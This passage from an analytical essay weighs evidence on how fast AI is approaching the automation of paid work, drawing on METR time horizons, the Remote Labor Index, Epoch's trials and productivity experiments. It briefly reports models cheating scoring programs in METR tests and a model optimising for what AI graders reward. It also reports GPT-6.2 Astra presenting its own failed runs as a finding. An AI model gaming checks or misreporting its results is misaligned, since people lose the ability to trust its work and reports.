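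Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which is growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or a factor of about 17 a year. Most later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, or a factor of eight a year. The estimates for recent years are based on few models, so one exceptional release can change them a lot.

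In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. This lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. But the correction affected recent models most, so the 89-day doubling time from January is probably a little too short.

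The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Even the doubling time could be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to more skilled people, and only METR has the data to check this.

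Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive, but the later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours was almost entirely in the range where longer tasks are harder.

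### Where the measurements stop working

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the newest models failed. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimates of how long people take were also least reliable for long tasks, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 in its set.

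Another problem is that models sometimes cheat, satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious attempts. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and considered none of them robust.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR discards those attempts. The model's 50% horizon is therefore shorter than a day under the first rule and longer than a day under the other two. The choice of rule would matter less if the test included many longer tasks that the model clearly failed.

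In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's update to its time horizon plot included much longer tasks than before, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

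### Success half the time

Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are far shorter. On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the same tasks, according to computer scientist Boaz Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory). Between the two models, the 50% horizon thus doubled while the 80% horizon barely grew. This difference may have been mostly noise, since Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80% a few months later, on the revised tasks. Over the longer period that Kwa and colleagues studied, the two horizons grew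 at nearly the same pace, and the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

For unsupervised work, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon, but even that is too lenient for many jobs, since few firms would keep an accountant who got one in five accounts wrong. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve through Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. I doubt anyone should take that figure literally, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

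A model that succeeds 50% of the time can still save time if someone checks its work. Kwa and colleagues tried models on repairs to METR's own software, and the engineers who maintained it took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempt. If a repair would take an engineer 20 minutes, letting such a model try first would reduce the engineer's average time to 13.5 minutes, because the engineer would spend 3.5 minutes checking and still have to do the repair half the time. For a five-minute repair, the average would rise to six minutes, so the engineer would be faster without the model.

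Running the model again after a failure helps on only some tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a target for extrapolation. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn a firm's business as they do. The researchers could not rule out that such a system would be transformative, even if it succeeded only half the time.

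Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 24 if it doubles every seven. Counting from March 2026, a month-long horizon would arrive between mid-2027 and spring 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected it for around mid-2029 on the long-run trend. The table shows how much the projected date depends on the starting point.

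| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| 1.6 hours (50%, if real work is ten times harder) | 6.7 | 27 months | 47 months |

An error in the measured horizon matters much less than an error in how fast it grows. Even if METR's tasks overstated the horizon tenfold, the date would be only 13 months later at the faster pace. If the pace halved, every remaining doubling would take twice as long.

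*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers have recently been able to increase spending on reinforcement learning very fast because it started as a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large share, it can't keep growing so much faster than the whole budget.

AI may speed up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's own index as 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic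 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Even if a month-long horizon arrives on schedule, the system still has to be cheap enough and firms still have to reorganise around it, as with any gain on a benchmark. Anyone who infers a transformed economy from the horizon is also making these assumptions:

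- The ability extends well beyond software. By Barak's estimate, automating the whole software industry would raise GDP by only about 2%.
- Firms can give the system the background knowledge that an employee picks up on the job.
- It is reliable enough to work unsupervised, or people can check a month's work in much less than a month.

METR has begun to compare the costs of human and AI work using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which spending on a person starts to produce more improvement than spending the same amount on an AI system. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It roughly estimates that human contributors need 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

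According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5's result is roughly what its three-hour time horizon would predict, since a person needs several times that long to gain each 1%.

### Tidy tasks and real work

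METR's tasks are tidier than most work. A program can score them, and almost none involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

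Barak draws a similar conclusion. He is sure that there is a "messiness tax" when models move from benchmarks to real work, but he suspects that it may be a constant factor. For example, a model that can do ten-hour benchmark tasks might manage only one-hour tasks in an office, and both figures would double together. Performance on real work would then lag behind benchmark performance by a fixed number of months.

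I find this plausible but far from established. A program scored even METR's messiest tasks, so the comparison leaves out work that nobody can score automatically, which is also the work that developers find hardest to train models on. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The poor results on judgment tasks in November are consistent with that finding, though one round of testing can't show whether progress on those tasks is slower.

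Much real work also depends on knowledge of a particular workplace. When METR gave contractors some of the repairs to its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One repair, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but models failed at it in all 30 attempts. The models' results were roughly what the contractors' times would predict. A 16-hour horizon may therefore correspond to one to three hours of work for someone who knows the project, although this estimate rests on only four repairs.

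METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software, to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed widely in length and the data were weaker. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure may not apply to some work, since AI success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects does not fall as the time humans need to complete them rises.

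AI companies' records of their own research avoid some of these problems, because the tasks are real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. These figures contradict the writer Ramez Naam's interpretation of the first ones OpenAI published, for January to July, which he read as flat.

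Naam now makes a different case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. He estimates this horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

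The 33-fold gap is less serious than it seems, partly because the higher figure is projected from scores on the Epoch index, and nobody has confirmed it by testing the models on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's times reflect how long its own researchers would need, the difference in speed between insiders and contractors could also account for a factor of 5 to 18.

The slow growth is harder to explain away, but it may be specific to high reliability. If we draw a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's pace. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. The 80% values are uncertain because they extend the curves far below the two-hour tasks they are based on, but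 the October value happens to agree with Naam's.

If that is right, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks in 2026 without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Some of the unreliability comes from the agents being worse at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

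## Trials of AI on whole pieces of paid work

OpenAI's records of its own agents come from one unusual workplace. Researchers can get a broader picture by giving AI systems work that people have already been paid to do and comparing the results. The best-known trial of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, a project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

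For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. They rejected more than half of the 550 projects they collected this way and added a few dozen from other sources. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, which works out to a little over $20 an hour.

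Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the deliverable the professional produced. One client wants a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. A third supplies an old floor plan, photos and measurements, and wants a clean plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

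The AI system gets the brief and the files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it is as good as the professional's and a client would accept it, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

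Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The organisers report that judges agree 94.4% of the time, but judges would often agree by chance when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The judges also know which deliverable is the professional's, so prejudice against AI work could lower the scores.

### From 6 projects to 99

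| Leaderboard | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July score comes from the primary leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. On 22 October, Scale Labs ranked Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, by 51 projects to 50. The November score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard of 10 November. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points either way. Chance could therefore explain the order of the next two models, but not Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5.

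Fable 5's score was also reported as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when they lost access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and would have dropped to 14.6% if the other 22 projects had all failed. The 15.8% on the leaderboard matches 38 passes out of 240.

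The agents' test setup improved along with the models between October 2025 and July 2026. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that at launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project and worked through either a command line or a simulated desktop. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, the researchers were running each model family in its strongest commercial scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). They also added a desktop with over 30 professional applications, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticise each deliverable until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget rose to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

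The July results don't include an older model in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models themselves. Comparisons between models tested at the same time are more reliable. In July, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, though with three times the budget. In November, Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 43. Welingelichte Kringen mentions a time limit and a budget but not whether either had changed since July, which matters given such a large gain in about ten weeks. Ten of the projects are public and may have been in the training data, but they can account for at most four percentage points.

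When the Center for AI Safety announced the November result, it claimed that the score doubles every three months. This is about right for the past year, but a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds of success (passes divided by failures) have no upper limit, and they doubled roughly every 2.6 months. If that continued, the score would reach 90% around late August 2027. This calculation counts gains from better scaffolds and bigger budgets as progress in the models, and it assumes that the remaining projects are only somewhat harder than the ones AI can already do.

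### What a pass is worth

The projects that AI could do at first paid less than average. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that the AI agent Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, for which it would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money.

The index also has a measure of how much AI could save clients, which the researchers call autoflation. For each project it takes the cheaper of the human price and the cost of a successful AI attempt:

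saving = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project) ÷ (sum of the human prices)

Suppose a client has ten projects, each of which a freelancer would do for $200. An AI attempt costs $50, and four of the ten attempts succeed. If the client used AI for only those four and freelancers for the rest, he would pay 4 × $50 + 6 × $200 = $1,400 instead of $2,000, so the measured saving is 30%. But he doesn't know in advance which four will succeed. If he tries AI on all ten and hires a freelancer for the six failures, he pays $1,700 and saves 15%. If checking the AI's work costs another $30 per project, he saves nothing.

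By the same reasoning, the automation rate matters more than the price of each attempt. If Fable 5 had reached the $150 cap on every project in July, each success would have cost about $950, well above the average freelance price. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per success. Actual costs were presumably lower, since the researchers set the cap high enough that most projects would not reach it.

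### Longer projects are no harder

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on the index by grouping its projects by how long they had taken the professionals. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

Project times follow a log-normal distribution, and the reported median and average imply that about two thirds of the projects took between 3 and 45 hours. On a curve like METR's with a steepness *β* of 1, a model that passed 16% of the 11.5-hour projects would pass about 42% of the 3-hour ones and 5% of the 45-hour ones. A drop that large would be easy to see, even with only 38 passes.

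The kind of work seems to matter much more than its length. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game, tasks that are quick for a skilled person. Yet they finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length predicts difficulty within programming, where METR does most of its measuring. Length may also predict difficulty within other kinds of work, since combining results from different kinds can hide a fall in AI's success rate on longer projects if AI is good at the kinds where projects tend to be longer.

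If success doesn't depend on a project's length, there is no length at which the success rate crosses 50%, and so no time horizon to extrapolate. A model could reach METR's month-long horizon in software and still fail to produce a decent ten-hour architectural drawing. Remote work would then be automated one kind at a time, rather than steadily from short jobs to long ones. This could change as models improve, and the July analysis predates the models that pass many more projects.

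### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about as many of four older systems' projects as human judges had, then used it to judge two newer models.

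| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted 2.9 times as many GPT-5.5 projects as human judges did, and 2.3 times as many Opus 4.8 projects. Human judges must have rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but exaggerated the progress between them. It passed about six times as many projects from the newer models as from the older ones, while human judges passed a little over twice as many.

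An AI judge tends to miss the same faults that an AI worker leaves in. For example, GPT-5.5's picture of a finished bathroom looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and operating 3D software is among the things current agents are worst at.

The same problem can affect any test that an AI marks, especially if models have learned what AI graders score highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with this problem. When an AI has marked open-ended work, people need to confirm a sudden rise in the newest models' scores before treating it as economic evidence.

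### Which projects still fail

In the most detailed analysis of failures, which dates from the launch, Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were of unprofessional quality, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, showing for example a house that changed from one view to the next. Many failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos and other images, along with some reports and data work. The agents were better at making something new from a simple request than at editing a client's files or following a precise brief with many steps.

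Scale AI concluded at the time that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. A year later, the best system passed 99 projects, up from six. The early list of what AI can do is therefore a poor guide to the present, and it was based on very few successes even then. Welingelichte Kringen repeated much the same list alongside Fable 5.2's score, but the list describes the earlier agents and can't explain the newer result.

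The more recent July results suggest that the remaining failures had become subtler. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Its floor plan was the most accurate of any model's. The Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would have rejected the ring, the floor plan and the model's animated advertisement.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

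A freelance project comes with a clear brief, but employees often have to work out what their employer wants. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave the best agents some of his own regular tasks in February 2026. The agents failed all of them, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then extended the idea to other staff in the Epoch Automation Reports. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. They marked the results against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

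The models did better on well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, when asked to run a pilot experiment, allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked to make a graphic and had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read.

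The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so a score of 65% can overstate how much of the work is done. One missed requirement can also spoil the whole job, as in the ten-part example. A mistake like GPT-6 Astra's is easy to overlook in a report that otherwise reads well.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. AI's complete failure on the remaining tasks is therefore partly due to how the tasks are selected. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, only tasks that AI can't do will remain, however many it has removed. The number of tasks removed, which is one so far, is the better measure of progress.

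In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that by then had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 had recently passed 41% of the freelance projects, but the two standards differ. Upwork clients had paid a little over $20 an hour for a self-contained job, while Epoch asks for work it could publish under its own name. Epoch is also a single small organisation whose staff do unusually analytical work.

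### Why GDPval scores run higher

AI models did much better on OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025. OpenAI recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience in fields such as finance, law and retail, and had them design realistic tasks that would take a professional four to seven hours on average. Other experts and AI models then did the tasks. A third group compared the results without knowing which were the AI's, spending about an hour on each question. The human experts won only narrowly, according to Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. The models lost mostly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less often because of factual errors.

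The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% within weeks of that result. Most of the difference comes from how the two tests define success.

| | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Past freelance projects | The regular work of Epoch's staff | Experts' designs for the test |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client | Every requirement for an employee's work | Better than another expert's work in a blind comparison |
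| Expected score if AI were exactly as good as the people | Below 100% | 100% | About 50% |

An AI as good as the experts should win about half of blind comparisons, so a score near 50% means parity. An AI can also win with work that no client would accept, if the expert's attempt is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work has to match a deliverable that the organisers chose as a standard. A second freelancer of equal skill would presumably fall short of that standard on some projects too, so 41% may be closer to human performance than it sounds.

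Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration, which suit language models much better than video or 3D design. GDPval also supplies the context for each task, while in Epoch's tasks the model must gather much of it. GDPval's shorter tasks may matter less than one would expect, since task length had no effect on success within the Remote Labor Index.

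OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal version with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. These gains are measured against older models, so they don't show how the new models compare with professionals.

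### What the trials leave out

The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work that involves talking to clients, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. It also excludes some work for practical reasons, such as back-end programming, which judges could not easily inspect in a browser. The 41% result on these projects therefore can't be read as 41% of remote work, let alone of all work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick makes a similar point about tests of computer work in general, arguing that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

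The briefs may also be easier than the ones clients write. The freelancers who had finished the projects supplied the briefs, and the researchers made sure that each one contained everything needed for the job. In ordinary work, clients often leave out something important or change their minds halfway through, and a good freelancer asks for clarification. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's publication list, Greg Burnham and Florian Brand wrote for Epoch in February 2026 that they expected progress on such benchmarks to accompany economic usefulness, but thought the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

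None of these trials measures the value of having someone responsible for the work. When an architect's floor plan is wrong, the client can demand corrections or sue, and the architect's reputation suffers. Whoever passes on an AI system's plan has to answer for its errors, and so will want to check it first. A firm may keep paying a professional solely to take this responsibility, even when the AI's plans are just as good.

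Even with these omissions, the trials are better evidence about transformation than exam-like tests are. They test whether AI can finish paid work as well as answer questions, and human judges make it harder for developers to train for them directly. A sceptic who thought that AI would master tests and then stall could easily have predicted rising exam scores, but would have found it much harder to predict a rise from 2.5% to 41% on freelance projects in about a year.

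Suppose the person who gave transformation a 20% chance in 2022 thought such a rise was 50% likely if transformation is coming and 25% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her estimate from 20% to 33%, compared with 24% for fast gains on tests. These probabilities are also invented, and the rise and the test gains are not independent evidence.

The automation rate can also understate the value of AI, because it counts work that is nearly good enough as failure. A designer given a rejected ring model from Fable 5 might fix the prongs in an hour and save most of a day, or might find it quicker to start again.

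## Experiments with people who use AI at work

Researchers can test whether flawed AI work saves professionals time by giving AI to some workers, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Ideally, they decide at random who gets it. If workers chose for themselves, the most capable might adopt AI first, and their good results would look like an effect of the tool. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference between them probably comes from AI.

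These experiments measure how having AI affects people's work, which can differ a lot from what the model does alone. A mediocre model can help someone who picks out its good suggestions, while even an excellent one doesn't help someone who ignores it, and can slow people down if checking its work takes longer than doing the job by hand.

### Support agents and consultants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the winter of 2021. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The study was not a randomised trial, and it mostly covers a period before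 ChatGPT.

The researchers estimated that the assistant helped agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, a gain of 15%. They compared each agent's improvement with that of agents who did not have the assistant in the same months, and allowed for time in the job. Simpler comparisons would mislead, because managers decided which agents got the assistant and when. The 1,636 agents who had it resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it, but they had already resolved 2.0 an hour beforehand. Some of their 25% rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may also reflect growing experience.

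This method assumes that both sets of agents would otherwise have improved at the same pace. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, which gave a similar result. However, the researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they used all the other agents for comparison. Older articles often quote the 2023 version of the paper, which gave a gain of 14%, and 34% for novices.

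Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. The assistant's makers had given extra weight to top performers' chats in training, and weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. They kept some of the benefit even when the software was down, so they had apparently learned from it.

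A tool that spreads the best workers' habits can be very valuable to a call centre, but the gain comes once and is limited by how good those workers already are. Faster growth year after year would require tools that keep improving what the best workers can do.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which support agents with an AI assistant also replied more quickly. They wrote a larger share of the messages, and customers had to write less.

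In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' 2023 experiment, which made the word "jagged" popular, AI helped management consultants on some tasks and hurt them on another. On 18 realistic tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who had the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. Consultants who started below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On a further task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* points out that some AI answers look credible even when they are wrong. A single task chosen this way shows that AI can make good professionals' work worse, but not how often it does so in an ordinary week.

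People also differ in how well they spot bad answers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. AI may therefore reduce existing differences between workers but create a new one based on how well they use it.

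### Developers who were slower and felt faster

Support agents who were already good at the job gained least from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI affects experts in software development. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

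Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Other experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can increase without developers getting more done. The researchers here instead measured how long developers took to do work they had defined before the random assignment. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

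| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured over 246 tasks | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had taken about 80 minutes with it, but they had actually taken 119. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the models lacked information about the unwritten conventions of the projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

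The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers' expertise and the size of the projects also make the result a poor guide to programming in general. Becker and colleagues say that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. But even a finding of no effect would have been far from the experts' forecasts.

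The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more for the wider argument, because surveys often ask workers how much time AI saves them. These developers had forecast fairly well which tasks would take longer, and had just spent many hours using the tools, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

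### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

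METR does not trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. One developer who did take part compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

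One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose this developer has one such task, and eight others that each take two hours by hand and 5% less time with AI. All nine would take 36 hours by hand and 17.2 hours with AI, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial's measured saving is 5%.

The missing tasks probably make METR's estimates too low, but nobody knows by how much. The 20 hours are the developer's guess, and guesses of this kind proved wrong in the earlier trial. Developers may also use AI for jobs they would never have thought worth 20 hours, so the time saved can exceed the value gained. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

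Measuring time has also become harder because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For example, a repair might take a developer an hour by hand. If an agent takes 50 minutes but needs only ten minutes of the developer's attention, leaving the rest for other work, AI has saved 17% of the elapsed time and 83% of the developer's time.

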